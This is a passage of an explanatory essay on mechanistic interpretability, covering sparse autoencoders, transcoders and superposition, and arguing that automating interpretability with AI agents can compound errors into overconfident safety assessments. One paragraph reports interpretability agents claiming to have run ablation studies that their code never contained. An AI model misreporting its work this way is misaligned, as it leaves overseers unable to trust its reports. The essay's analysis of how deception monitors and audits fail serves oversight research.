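# How automated interpretability could multiply errors in the features and circuits it relies on

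## Features, circuits and the plan to automate their study

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain how a trained neural network arrives at its outputs. Developers design the training process, but they don't write the inner workings of the network it produces, and nobody understands most of them. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025), a review of the field, describes the usual method, in which researchers break the network into parts, guess what each part does, and then test the guesses. In recent years the parts have mostly been "features", which are things the network represents, and "circuits", which are groups of connected features that together carry out some behaviour.

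Networks contain too many candidate parts for people to study by hand, so researchers have begun to give the work to AI systems, an approach called automated interpretability. Language models describe the parts, and AI agents design experiments on them and report conclusions. The results depend on how the network was first divided into parts, and that division is an unproven hypothesis about how networks work.

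### Activations, neurons and layers

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each one into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, and the last layer predicts the next token. Activations are the numbers the network computes at a given point for a given input. Weights are the numbers set during training, and they stay the same for every input.

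In a transformer, the design behind most language models, each layer has two sublayers. Attention moves information from one token's position to another. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) then works on each position separately. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, give the standard equations, which for a single position come down to

$$x_{\text{mid}} = x_{\text{pre}} + \sum_{h} \text{attn}_h, \qquad x_{\text{next}} = x_{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x_{\text{mid}})$$

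where $h$ runs over the attention heads, the parallel units of the attention sublayer. Both sublayers add their output to the running vector and never overwrite it. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream.

The neurons are in the MLP. Each one takes a weighted sum of the incoming numbers and applies a simple nonlinear function, classically the ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. The result is the neuron's activation, a single number for each token. The activations of $d$ neurons define a point in a space with $d$ axes, one per neuron. A direction in that space is a weighted combination of neurons, and a single neuron corresponds to a direction along one axis.

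### Why the neuron failed as a unit

The vocabulary of features and circuits goes back to work on image recognition. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied a vision network called InceptionV1 neuron by neuron and made three claims they called speculative: that features are the fundamental unit of neural networks and correspond to directions, that weights connect features into circuits, and that similar features and circuits form in different networks. They had some very good examples, such as neurons that respond to curves at one orientation. The weights that feed these neurons from earlier curve detectors themselves trace out a curve. The team could set the weights by hand from their understanding of the circuit and get a detector that behaved much like the original.

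They also presented the claims as tentative, modelling them on Theodor Schwann's three claims about cells from 1839, the last of which, about how cells form, turned out to be badly wrong.

Many neurons respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic, and a neuron with a single meaning monosemantic. Language models have polysemantic neurons too. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Polysemantic neurons make it hard to label neurons and even harder to trace circuits. As Olah and colleagues pointed out, a connection between two neurons with five meanings each amounts to 25 connections that nobody can consider separately.

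One circuit in InceptionV1 suggested an explanation. A middle layer contains a dedicated car detector, but the next layer spreads the car signal across several neurons that mostly detect dogs. Olah and colleagues called this superposition and interpreted it as a way to save neurons, since a later layer can still separate the signals as long as cars and dogs seldom appear together.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) developed the idea into a detailed hypothesis. A space with $d$ dimensions has at most $d$ mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of *almost* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with $d$. A network could therefore give each feature its own direction and represent many more features than it has neurons. The drawback is interference, which means that when one feature is active, features with overlapping directions look slightly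 active too. If features are sparse, meaning that each is absent on most inputs, overlapping features are rarely active together, and a ReLU can filter out much of the remaining interference.

To show that this can happen, the team built tiny networks on synthetic data whose features they had chosen. Each network had to compress feature values $x$ into fewer dimensions, $h = Wx$, and then recover them as $x' = \text{ReLU}(W^{T}h + b)$. With five features and two dimensions, a network trained on dense features kept the two most important and dropped the other three. Once the features became sparse, it began to store extra ones at overlapping angles. The same network without the ReLU never did so. Because the team knew the features in advance, superposition is an established fact in this setting. They did not claim the same for real networks, and called it "very unclear" what would carry over.

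Polysemanticity, which is observed in neurons, is easily confused with superposition, which is one of several explanations for it. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, note that a network can have polysemantic neurons even when all its feature directions are at right angles, if those directions are rotated as a set relative to the neuron axes.

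Bricken and colleagues give a different counterexample. Suppose a network has one neuron that is either on or off, and four mutually exclusive features, A to D, each of which calls for a different next token. If the neuron is on for A alone, the network predicts A correctly and must guess among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.8$. If the neuron is on for both A and B, the network always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is $\ln 2 \approx 0.7$. Training therefore favors the neuron that responds to two features, although nothing is in superposition. The example was relevant to the team's own work at Anthropic, where they had trained networks in which superposition could not arise and found that the neurons were still polysemantic.

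### The sparse autoencoder

That left the option of training an ordinary network and untangling it afterwards. If activations are sums of a few feature directions drawn from a long list, then perhaps an algorithm can recover the list from a large enough sample of activations. Mathematicians know the problem as sparse dictionary learning. The version that caught on is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE, a small second network that rebuilds the activations of the first. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, write it as an encoder and a decoder:

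$$z = \text{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}$$

Here $x$ is an activation vector with $d$ numbers, and $z$ is a list of $n$ numbers, one for each entry of the dictionary. These entries are the latents. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction that belongs to one latent, and the decoder adds up the directions in the amounts that $z$ gives. The two $b$ terms in the encoder are constant offsets. Training adjusts all of this to minimise

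$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error, which measures how much of the activation the dictionary fails to reproduce. The second is the sparsity penalty, which adds up the sizes of all latent activations, so every active latent increases the loss. The constant $\lambda$ sets the weight of this penalty.

A dictionary's width, $n$, is its total number of latents, usually many times $d$. Its L0 is the average number of latents active on a token. Gao and colleagues also trained a variant called TopK, which keeps the $k$ largest latents, sets the rest to zero and drops the penalty. This lets the experimenter set L0 directly and avoids the penalty's side effect of pushing all latent activations towards zero.

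A small made-up case shows the trade-off. Take the activation $x = (2.0, 2.4, 1.1)$ and a dictionary of four latents with the directions $(1,0,0)$, $(0,1,0)$, $(0,0,1)$ and $(0.6,0.8,0)$, and ignore the offsets. Suppose the encoder sets latent 3 to 1, latent 4 to 3, and the others to zero. The decoder returns

$$\hat{x} = 1\cdot(0,0,1) + 3\cdot(0.6,0.8,0) = (1.8,\ 2.4,\ 1.0)$$

So L0 is 2 on this token, and the squared error is $0.2^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.05$. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the penalty is $0.1 \times (1+3) = 0.4$ and the loss is 0.45. The same dictionary can rebuild $x$ perfectly from latents 1, 2 and 3, with activations of 2.0, 2.4 and 1.1. The error drops to zero but the penalty rises to 0.55, so the two-latent version has the lower loss. With $\lambda = 0.01$, the three-latent version has the lower loss, at 0.055 against 0.09.

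A real training run fits the dictionary to billions of activations at once, which constrains it much more than a single example can. But the loss has the same terms, and none of them depends on whether the network itself uses the direction $(0.6,0.8,0)$ as one feature or as a mixture of two.

Bricken and colleagues tried the method on a transformer with one layer and 512 MLP neurons, about the smallest language model that needs it. They trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on 8 billion activation vectors and found many latents much easier to interpret than the neurons. Researchers were hopeful at the time, and Chris Olah of Anthropic called superposition "now primarily an engineering problem", as quoted in the online explainer *What are polysemantic neurons*.

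### Features are hypotheses, latents are entries in a file

Here, a feature is a property of the input or of the computation that the network itself represents, and a latent is one entry in a trained dictionary. Researchers can inspect latents directly, but not the network's features. Shi and colleagues wrote in 2026 that the features of a trained network are usually unknown and that researchers estimate them with tools such as SAEs. These estimates can be wrong, for instance when a dictionary splits one of the network's features into several latents and still scores well.

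Researchers have not settled on a definition of "feature". Elhage and colleagues considered three and committed to none. Bricken and colleagues left open whether networks really consist of features or whether features are just a convenient description after the fact, though they took the appearance of similar latents in different models as a sign that features reflect something real. They also worried that a powerful dictionary-learning algorithm might find structure in the activations that the network itself cannot access, and they preferred the SAE partly because it is about as limited as the network's own layers.

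Many papers obscure the gap by calling the dictionary entries "features". Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) do so deliberately in *Circuit Tracing*, arguing that the word better captures the role these elements play in a computation. Sharkey and colleagues say "latent", because "feature" already has several meanings. When Ameisen and colleagues report dictionaries of up to 30 million features for Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model of the time, they are counting latents. The experimenters chose the size of the dictionary, so it doesn't measure how many features the model has.

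### From latents to circuits

An SAE describes the activations at one point in a network but not how the network computed them. The transcoder, which Dunefsky and colleagues developed for circuit analysis, has almost the same architecture, but it reads the input of an MLP sublayer and learns to imitate the sublayer's output. Its loss is $\|\text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x)\|_2^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1$, where $\text{TC}(x)$ is the transcoder's output. The influence of an earlier latent on a later one, along the direct path between them, is then the earlier latent's activation on the present input multiplied by a connection strength that is the same for every input. An SAE cannot provide this fixed connection strength.

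A replacement model is a copy of a network in which transcoders replace the MLPs, so the MLP steps run through latents. An attribution graph is a diagram drawn from such a copy for one prompt. Its nodes include the active latents, the input tokens, the candidate outputs and whatever the transcoders failed to reproduce. Its edges show how strongly each node influenced the next. In this kind of work, a circuit is usually a cluster of these nodes that a researcher has picked out and named, whereas the circuits of 2020 consisted of the network's own neurons and weights.

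### Why researchers want to automate the work

Reading latents by hand is practical for a hundred of them but too slow for the largest dictionaries. To compare transcoders with SAEs, Dunefsky and colleagues took 50 latents from each, shuffled them so that they could not tell which was which, and looked at the text that activated each one most. They judged 41 of the transcoder's latents and 38 of the SAE's interpretable. Gao and colleagues trained a dictionary of 16 million latents on a single layer of GPT-4, and 7% of those latents were dead (they had stopped activating). One person who spent a minute on each of the rest and worked 2,000 hours a year would need about 120 years to read them.

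Circuits add to the work. Ameisen and colleagues prune their attribution graphs heavily, but the pruned graph for a single prompt still often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges.

Automated labelling is the obvious response to the first problem. A language model receives passages on which a latent is active and writes a short description of what they have in common. Often a language model also grades the description. Interpretability agents go further. These AI systems choose and run their own experiments on a network, for example by writing new inputs or switching latents off, and then report their conclusions. Other tools fall between the two and automate a single stage of circuit work. *Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting*, for instance, presents a method for interpreting attribution graphs and tries it on short factual prompts with the small open model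 Gemma-2-2B.

All of these systems are normally given the latents they work on. A labeller can describe a latent badly, and a better labeller can correct the description, but neither is asked to judge whether the latent was worth describing. Sharkey and colleagues report broad agreement that how to divide a network correctly remains a central open problem. They leave undecided whether the superposition hypothesis is true or merely useful, which researchers were still disputing in 2026. Meanwhile, labels, graphs and agents' reports that rest on this hypothesis keep accumulating, and they may be unreliable if latents and circuits are the wrong units.

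## How a wrong unit becomes many wrong findings

Set out in full, the worry about automating this research is an argument with five premises:

1. Labels, circuits and audits describe a network in terms of units that somebody chose beforehand.
2. Some of these units do not match anything the network uses.
3. Findings that rest on a wrong unit can look sensible and pass the usual tests.
4. Automation yields more findings than people can check, and the AI systems that check the rest mostly work with the same units.
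5. Researchers and AI agents combine these findings and build on them.

If all five hold, a few bad choices of unit lead to many false findings, which people trust more than they should. The dependence on a prior choice of units is hard to dispute, but everything after that is open to challenge.

Several authors have made parts of this argument. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, describes the failures of SAEs as a loop in which the choice of dataset biases the dictionary, people read too much into its latents, weak validation lets strong claims through, and those claims influence the next dataset. Sharkey and colleagues wrote in 2025 that fully automating the methods of the time would not satisfactorily explain how models behave, and that flawed ways of dividing networks into parts were perhaps the most important problem with existing circuit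 work.

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed version of this argument, for alignment research as a whole, meaning research on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The paper argues that AI agents could produce a convincing but badly wrong assessment of a new system's safety even if none of the agents is trying to deceive anyone. Interpretability is only one kind of evidence the paper considers, but its reasoning about shared errors applies directly to interpretability.

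### Four ways for a unit to be wrong

If a latent labelled "Paris" turns out to respond to every capital city, a better label will fix the error. Relabelling won't help when the unit itself is wrong, because no description of it will be a correct account of the network. A unit can be wrong in at least four ways.

A set of units can be incomplete. Sharkey and colleagues mention that dictionaries trained on ordinary pretraining text generally lacked good latents for refusing harmful requests, while dictionaries trained on chat data had them. An agent that searched the first kind of dictionary for the cause of a refusal would find some loosely related latents or nothing. It could easily conclude that the network has no refusal mechanism, when the dictionary just lacks good latents for it.

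Units can also fail to be unique. Two dictionaries with different latents may explain the same activations about equally well, and two circuits may explain the same behaviour equally well. *From Approximation to Emergence* points out that no general theorem shows that the features researchers recover are the only possible ones or the full set. A finding can therefore be accurate about one dictionary but false as a claim about "the" mechanism in the network. Two agents with different dictionaries could disagree even if neither made a mistake in its experiments.

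Other units are products of the training objective. The activation (2.0, 2.4, 1.1) in the worked example came out as two latents or three depending on $\lambda$, which the experimenter picks. Real dictionaries have similar problems. According to *Sparse but Wrong* (2025), setting the wrong L0 makes an SAE learn the wrong features. *DECODE* (2026) uses the term "incoherent splitting" for pairs of latents with an arbitrary boundary between them, such as two latents that each respond to some mathematical terms and not others for no discernible reason. A labeller will still write a label for each. Suppose a latent for cats also responds to raccoons. The network's own cat detector may confuse the two animals, or the SAE may have introduced the confusion, and the examples that activate the latent look the same either way.

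Finally, the units can be of the wrong kind. *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a post written at Apollo Research, argues that methods which break up activations one layer at a time will probably find features that help explain the statistics of the activations but that the network's later computations may not use.

One dictionary can have all of these faults, and the remedies differ. More latents or better data may fill a gap, but they do not show which of two equally good dictionaries the network uses. If the network does not work with single directions, even a perfect dictionary of directions describes it incorrectly.

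### Would the usual tests notice?

Sharkey and colleagues write that when a description fails a test, researchers must improve either the description or the division of the network into parts. Most automated systems can only improve the description. If a labeller's description of a latent scores badly, the labeller will try another, and after enough attempts it may find a complicated one that scores well. The failed test was evidence against using that latent as a unit, but the system had no way to replace it.

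Ordinary checks give limited protection even when agents run experiments. Tan (2025), in *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, presented MechEvalAgent, an agent that reviews the work of other interpretability agents. It checks whether the code carried out the plan, whether another agent can reproduce the result, and whether the finding helps to predict what happens in new settings. These checks are useful against sloppy work. Tan described agents that claimed to have run ablation studies, which switch off part of the network, when their code contained none. But an experiment based on a bad latent can follow its plan exactly and reproduce perfectly, because the second agent loads the same dictionary. Prediction in new settings is a better test of the latent, though it was also the hardest to define, since human reviewers disagree about what it means for a finding to generalise.

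A comment on *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* suggests another test, an intervention that changes a candidate feature while the network runs and checks whether the output changes as expected. This can expose structure that is present in the data but irrelevant to the network. So wrong units pass some of the usual tests but are much less likely to pass others. A test can catch a wrong unit only if the unit could cause a bad result and researchers would then attribute that result to the unit.

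### More errors at the same rate

The claim that automation "multiplies" errors can mean three things, and the mildest is that there will be more of them. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, estimated that labelling 1.5 million latents from the small model GPT-2 would cost $1,300 with the open model Llama 3.1, against about $200,000 with earlier methods. If one label in ten were wrong, a rate chosen only for the example, the $1,300 run would produce 150,000 wrong labels.

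Someone who looks up a single label has the same one-in-ten chance of being misled whatever the size of the set, but people can check a smaller share of a larger set. A team with time to examine 1,500 labels can cover a tenth of a set of 15,000 but only a thousandth of a set of 1.5 million. Labellers are prone to unfaithful explanations, as *DECODE* notes, so researchers rely on automatic scores to find the bad labels.

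These scores have errors of their own. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, by van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, reports experiments on four kinds of score and two models, in which the scores depended on choices in the scoring procedure as well as on stable properties of the latents. A flaw in the procedure can affect every label it scores, so the errors are no longer independent. A large number of findings can then also mislead because they share the same flaw.

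### More confidence in shared errors

Imagine $n$ studies that each estimate how strongly a model's refusals depend on some feature. Each estimate is off by some amount $e_i$, with variance $s^2$. Part of the error, $c$, comes from the dictionary that all the studies use, and the rest, $u_i$, is peculiar to each study, so $e_i = c + u_i$. If the shared part accounts for a fraction $r$ of the variance and the parts are independent, the errors of any two studies have correlation $r$. Averaging the studies shrinks the $u_i$ and leaves $c$ alone:

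$$\text{Var}(\bar{e}) = s^2\left(r + \frac{1-r}{n}\right)$$

As an illustration, set $s = 1$ and $r = 0.3$.

| Number of findings | Variance of the average, independent errors | Variance of the average, $r = 0.3$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.37 |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.30 |

Increasing the number of studies from ten to ten thousand hardly makes their average more accurate. Someone who treated the ten thousand as independent would expect the average to have a standard error of about 0.01, but it is about 0.55, only slightly smaller than three independent studies would give.

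Bowkis and colleagues describe a similar case, in which an AI agent writes ten papers, each with evidence that its successor is not secretly pursuing its own goals. Together the papers look reassuring, but they all rely on the same theory of how AI agents behave. Even if each paper's measurements and stated uncertainty are correct, the combined assessment will still be overconfident. The same problem arises in interpretability when many findings rely on the assumption that one dictionary contains the model's features.

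The formula may even understate the problem, because it assumes that a single number describes how the errors are related. Bowkis and colleagues note that groups of papers can depend on each other even when no two of them are correlated. Nobody has measured $r$ for findings based on SAEs, so 0.3 is a guess.

Human researchers also share assumptions, and a hundred people working with one dictionary share its mistakes. But Jacob Pfau, an author of the same paper, argues in an online comment that human science corrects itself because separate groups make different mistakes and criticise each other. If one model, or a few closely related models, does most of the research, the errors become correlated across a whole field. He also thinks small judgements, such as what to plot or which pattern to mention, run through all of the work, so nobody can set them aside and check them separately.

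That is a good reason to expect a higher $r$ from AI researchers, though not for every kind of error. If the dictionary is the problem, using a different language model as the labeller will not help much, but a single model could lower the correlation by working with several very different sets of units. Automation makes this easier, but someone has to request it.

### Errors that become inputs

Errors can also accumulate as findings are joined together. A circuit links many units, and the account of it may depend on every link. Take, again as an illustration, a circuit with 20 links, each of which is right 95% of the time independently of the others. The chance that the whole circuit is right is

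$$0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$$

So 64% of such circuits would contain at least one wrong link, although each link looks reliable.

Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the errors are independent, though people often use this kind of calculation to argue that long chains of reasoning are hopeless. Links that depend on the same dictionary will tend to be right or wrong together. In the extreme case, the dictionary is fine 95% of the time and all 20 links are right, and otherwise all 20 are wrong, so the circuit is right 95% of the time. With other patterns of dependence, the chance of a fully correct circuit could fall to zero, even though each link still has a 95% chance of being right.

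The 36% estimate can therefore make circuits with errors seem far more common than they are. It also understates the harm when the shared part fails. If errors are independent, an agent that compares many circuits should find contradictions and can trace them to bad links. But if every circuit contains the same mistake, the circuits agree, and the agent may well count the agreement as confirmation.

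The last way in which errors multiply takes place over time. An agent reads a label, uses it to explain a circuit, and another agent cites the circuit in an audit. Let $e$ be the share of findings in one round of research that are wrong. In the next round, 10% of findings are wrong because of fresh mistakes. Of the remaining 90%, four in five rest on an earlier finding, and they inherit its error unless someone catches and repairs it, which happens with probability $d$. The new share is

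$$e' = 0.1 + 0.9 \cdot 0.8 \cdot (1-d) \cdot e$$

This too is only an illustration. Starting from 10% with nothing caught ($d=0$), the share rises to 17%, then 22%, then 26%, and settles at

$$e^* = \frac{0.1}{1-0.72} \approx 36\%$$

The match with the 36% for circuits is a coincidence. If checks catch half the inherited errors, the share settles at 16%. If they catch 90% ($d = 0.9$), it settles at about 11%, just above the rate of fresh mistakes.

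In this model, with these numbers, the share of wrong findings rises and then levels off. But the model assumes that each finding depends on only one earlier finding. If each depends on three, needs all three to be right, and their errors are independent, the share levels off at about 82% with no checks and 37% when checks catch half of the findings that inherit an error. Real research probably falls between the one-source and three-source cases, because many conclusions still hold when one of their sources is wrong.

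The result depends heavily on $d$, which is likely to be lower for wrong units than for ordinary mistakes. An agent can catch a bug by rerunning the code, but it will not catch a bad latent by consulting the same dictionary again. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) repeats earlier advice to treat automated labels only as hypotheses about what features mean. A later agent that retrieves a label from a database as a plain description can easily take it as fact instead, which also lowers $d$ for labels in particular.

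Bowkis and colleagues expect a related problem when agents begin to invent the measures they use to judge research. A flaw in such a measure passes into all the work that optimises for it. They also expect reviewers under pressure from a large volume of AI-generated work to miss more mistakes, which would lower $d$ as the number of findings grows.

### The case for automatic verification

One hopeful argument about automating interpretability depends on being able to verify progress automatically. The first step is to score whole interpretation methods on what they help someone do, so that nobody has to decide whether a label or circuit is true.

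One AI agent develops a method for analysing a network, and a second agent uses the analysis to solve tasks that the first has never seen. The second agent is scored on how much accuracy it gains and how much computing it saves compared with studying only the network's inputs and outputs. Suitable tasks have answers that take a lot of work to predict but little to check, such as how widely a jailbreak, an input that gets around a model's safety training, will work on other requests. The first agent can divide the network however it likes. The second agent should score worse with a dictionary full of artifacts than with a better set of units, so the process encourages the first agent to choose better units, whereas ordinary labelling takes the units as given.

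The plan requires tasks with answers that a program can check, because an agent that optimises for a judging model's approval may simply learn the judge's biases. The tasks also have to be varied enough that learning a separate shortcut for each one isn't worthwhile. The winning method might still be a clever search over inputs that reveals little about mechanisms. Most importantly, good scores on checkable tasks do not guarantee good answers to the questions that matter most for safety, such as whether a model is hiding its intentions, and some of those questions have no agreed measure.

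In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith is similarly most optimistic about research that people can check through experiments or formal methods, and hopes to use a lot of it to help automate the rest. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note written for colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, raises the related worry that alignment may offer too few tasks where researchers can safely try something and see how it turns out.

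Bowkis and colleagues accept that repeated testing has corrected bad ideas in science before. Physicists in the 19th century widely believed in the luminiferous aether, a supposed medium for light, until experiments and a better theory forced them to drop it. But they doubt that alignment can rely on this process, because the test of an overly optimistic assessment may be the release of a dangerous system.

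This doubt seems too broad for interpretability. A false account of a circuit in a small open model does no harm, and researchers can test and replace it repeatedly. The problem becomes serious when they take a method used where they can check its answers and rely on it for a decision about a system where they can't. The method's record on small models is then useful evidence, but the units may fail in ways the earlier tests did not cover.

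### Useful units that are not the true ones

Some researchers would reply that this argument sets too high a standard for a unit. Sharkey and colleagues acknowledge that the foundations are missing, but also say that "even confused concepts can be pragmatically useful". They cite a single latent that was more accurate than the official labels on a standard language test. They also note that a crude description might not distinguish a latent that recognises deception from one that helps to cause it. A monitor could flag both and still catch the one that helps to cause deception.

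This reply is strong where people can measure the benefit without relying on the units. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Automated interp Research Agenda* (2026) describes a good test, in which a hypothetical family doctor receives an AI system's prediction with an explanation of what happened inside the model, and the explanation is judged by whether it lets the doctor see when something is wrong. Researchers could give doctors cases with known answers and count how many of the system's mistakes they catch with and without the explanation. If doctors catch more with it, the explanation is useful for such cases, whether or not its latents are the right units. Measuring the benefit also limits the spread of errors, because the count will show when a unit doesn't help.

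The reply is much weaker for claims about what a network lacks. A monitor that catches 80% of the deceptive answers in a test is useful even if its latents are artifacts. But suppose an auditor searches the same dictionary, finds no active latent for deception and concludes that the network is honest. That conclusion depends on the dictionary being complete, which no success rate for the monitor can establish. The reply also fails when a later agent assumes that a useful latent is a real part of the network and builds a circuit on it, or when the network receives inputs unlike those in the test. In both cases, the measured benefit no longer applies to the claim.

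## How sparse dictionaries produce units the network may not have

An SAE is trained to minimise a loss, and researchers can work out which dictionaries make that loss small. In several cases the dictionary with the lowest loss differs from the network's own features, even if the network stores them as sparse sums of directions. A perfectly trained dictionary would still have these errors. Other errors come from the dictionary's size and settings, from random initialisation, or from representations that do not consist of single directions.

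### Splitting and absorption

In a small dictionary, Bricken and colleagues found one latent for base64, a way of writing binary data as text. In a larger dictionary they found three, for letters, digits and encoded ASCII characters within base64. Researchers call this feature splitting. Larger dictionaries often contain the specific latents but not the general one.

The sparsity penalty explains why. Suppose two latents with the unit-length directions $w_1$ and $w_2$ are active on some input at strengths $z_1$ and $z_2$. A single latent that points along their sum can rebuild the same activation, and its strength is only

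$$\|z_1 w_1 + z_2 w_2\| \le z_1 + z_2$$

When two active latents have different directions and the dictionary has latents to spare, replacing the two with a single latent for their combination lowers the sparsity penalty and leaves the reconstruction unchanged. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary can have six latents, one for each colour and one for each shape, and two of them are active for a blue square. A larger dictionary can have nine, one for each combination, so only the "blue square" latent is active. If the blue and square directions are perpendicular and each has a strength of 1, the penalty drops from 2 to about 1.41. All nine latents are easy to label, but the network has only six features.

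Absorption is a related problem that arises when one feature occurs only together with a broader one. Suppose a network has a direction for "starts with S" and another, at right angles to it, for the word "short". On that word, both are present at strength 1. The obvious dictionary has one latent for each direction. But the direction of the "short" latent can also include a share $\delta$ of the "starts with S" direction, and the "starts with S" latent is then weaker by $\delta$ on this word.

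| Share absorbed, $\delta$ | "Starts with S" latent on "short" | "Short" latent on "short" | Penalty (before multiplying by $\lambda$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.12 | 1.62 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.41 | 1.41 |

All three dictionaries reconstruct "short" perfectly, and they do not differ on any other S word. The penalty is $(1-\delta)+\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$, which falls steadily as $\delta$ rises, so training favours the last row. In that row, the "starts with S" latent is active on "sand" and "sister" but not on "short". *A is for Absorption* (2024) contains a proof that, for a family of dictionaries like this one, reconstruction stays perfect at every level of absorption, and the sparsity loss falls as absorption increases, as long as the narrower feature sometimes occurs.

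A language model that sees the examples on which the latent is most active will reasonably label it "words starting with S", but it doesn't see words like "short", on which the latent is inactive. An agent that later studies how the network spells "short" may conclude from this inactivity that the network has not encoded the first letter, although the "short" latent carries that information. The reconstruction error doesn't reveal the problem, because the reconstruction is perfect.

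### Moving latents from one dictionary to another

Some researchers hoped that a large enough dictionary would recover the network's true features. Leask and colleagues called such units canonical, meaning that the set is unique and complete and that its members do not break down into smaller parts. They looked for such a set in eight dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 latents for one layer of GPT-2 Small, and in two dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B.

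The stitching experiments added a latent from a larger dictionary to a smaller one. If the reconstruction error fell, the latent carried information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If the error rose, the smaller dictionary already covered that information and now represented it twice. Trying every combination would have taken too much computation, so latents were sorted by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. For GPT-2, a latent counted as novel if its similarity to every latent in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7.

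Of the 1,536 latents in the larger dictionary, 657 had no close match in the dictionary with 768. One of these novel latents responded to "make sure", and its nearest counterparts had a similarity of only about 0.3. Adding novel latents to the smaller dictionaries reduced the error on average, so the smaller dictionaries were incomplete. The other latents in the larger dictionaries mostly represented the same information more sparsely. Some resembled several latents in the smaller dictionary, as a "blue square" latent would resemble one for "blue" and one for "square".

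To test whether latents can be split into smaller parts, the team trained a second SAE, a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 directions of one of the GPT-2 dictionaries. The meta-SAE had 2,304 entries and used about four for each direction. It split the latent for Albert Einstein into entries for scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E, among others. It split the one for the Android operating system into mobile phones, operating systems and, less obviously, Californian cities. Given only the labels of the parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

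The meta-SAE explained about 55% of the variance in the directions, so nearly half of what distinguishes one latent from another is missing from these breakdowns. It is also an SAE with its own limit on active entries, and the parts it finds, such as "words starting with a capital E", may not be parts the network uses. The experiment is good evidence that latents in large dictionaries are often compounds, but much weaker evidence about what they are made of. Leask and colleagues were unsure whether canonical units exist, and advised researchers to try several widths and pick the one that suits the task.

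### Hedging and the wrong L0

*Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) found that if a dictionary has fewer latents than there are features, and the features are correlated, its latents merge parts of several features. The reconstruction term of the loss causes this merging.

Suppose a dictionary has a latent for feature A but none for feature B, and the network stores the two features at right angles. B is present on 30% of the inputs that contain A and on 10% of the rest, and both features and the latent have strength 1 when active. The decoder's constant offset can supply B's direction at strength 0.1 on every input. But when A is present, the best guess for B is 0.3, so the loss is lowest if the latent for A also includes 0.2 of B's direction. This reduces the average squared error on inputs with A from 0.25 to 0.21. If A and B never occurred together, the loss would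 be lowest if the latent included −0.1 of B's direction.

Chanin and colleagues think SAEs for language models almost certainly meet both conditions. They suspect that hedging is one of the main reasons SAEs do worse than methods trained on labelled examples.

A dictionary with enough latents mixes features in the same way if too few latents are allowed to be active at once. *Sparse but Wrong* demonstrates this on synthetic data with 50 orthogonal features, an average of 11 of them active. An SAE with an L0 of 11 recovered the features exactly. At an L0 of 18 it still got many right, but at an L0 of 5 every latent was a mixture.

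Because the researchers knew the features, they could also build the correct dictionary by hand and limit it to an L0 of 5. Its mean squared error was 4.88, while the SAE with the wrong latents reached 2.73. In a smaller test, they started training from the correct dictionary but set the L0 to 1.8, below the true value of 2, and training moved the SAE away from the correct dictionary. Papers commonly compare SAE designs by plotting reconstruction error against L0. When the L0 is too low, this comparison would rank the correct dictionary below the wrong one, and so would an automated system that tuned dictionaries by the same measure.

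Nobody knows the right L0 for a real language model. As a proxy, the researchers use the average similarity between latents, which should rise when many latents contain parts of the same features. In Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b, it rose steeply once L0 fell below about 200. The latents were also most useful for classifying text when L0 was near 200. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100, so many of them may have latents that mix features. The proxy is better at ruling out bad values than at finding the best one, since in one Gemma layer it stayed almost flat over a wide range. An L0 of 750 seemed too low for some latents and too high for others.

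### Deriving the oddities from the loss

Several of these problems follow from conditions that Dorrell (2026) derived in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*. These conditions must hold if no small change to a dictionary can reduce the standard loss, including its sparsity penalty.

Take two latents, $a$ and $b$, with an angle $\theta$ between their directions, and suppose $b$ is sometimes off. Write $\bar z_b$ for its average activation. For this pair, the condition is

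$$-\cos\theta \;\in\; \left[\ \min_{a\ \text{off}} \frac{z_b}{\bar z_b} - 1,\ \ \max_{a\ \text{off}} \frac{z_b}{\bar z_b} - 1\ \right]$$

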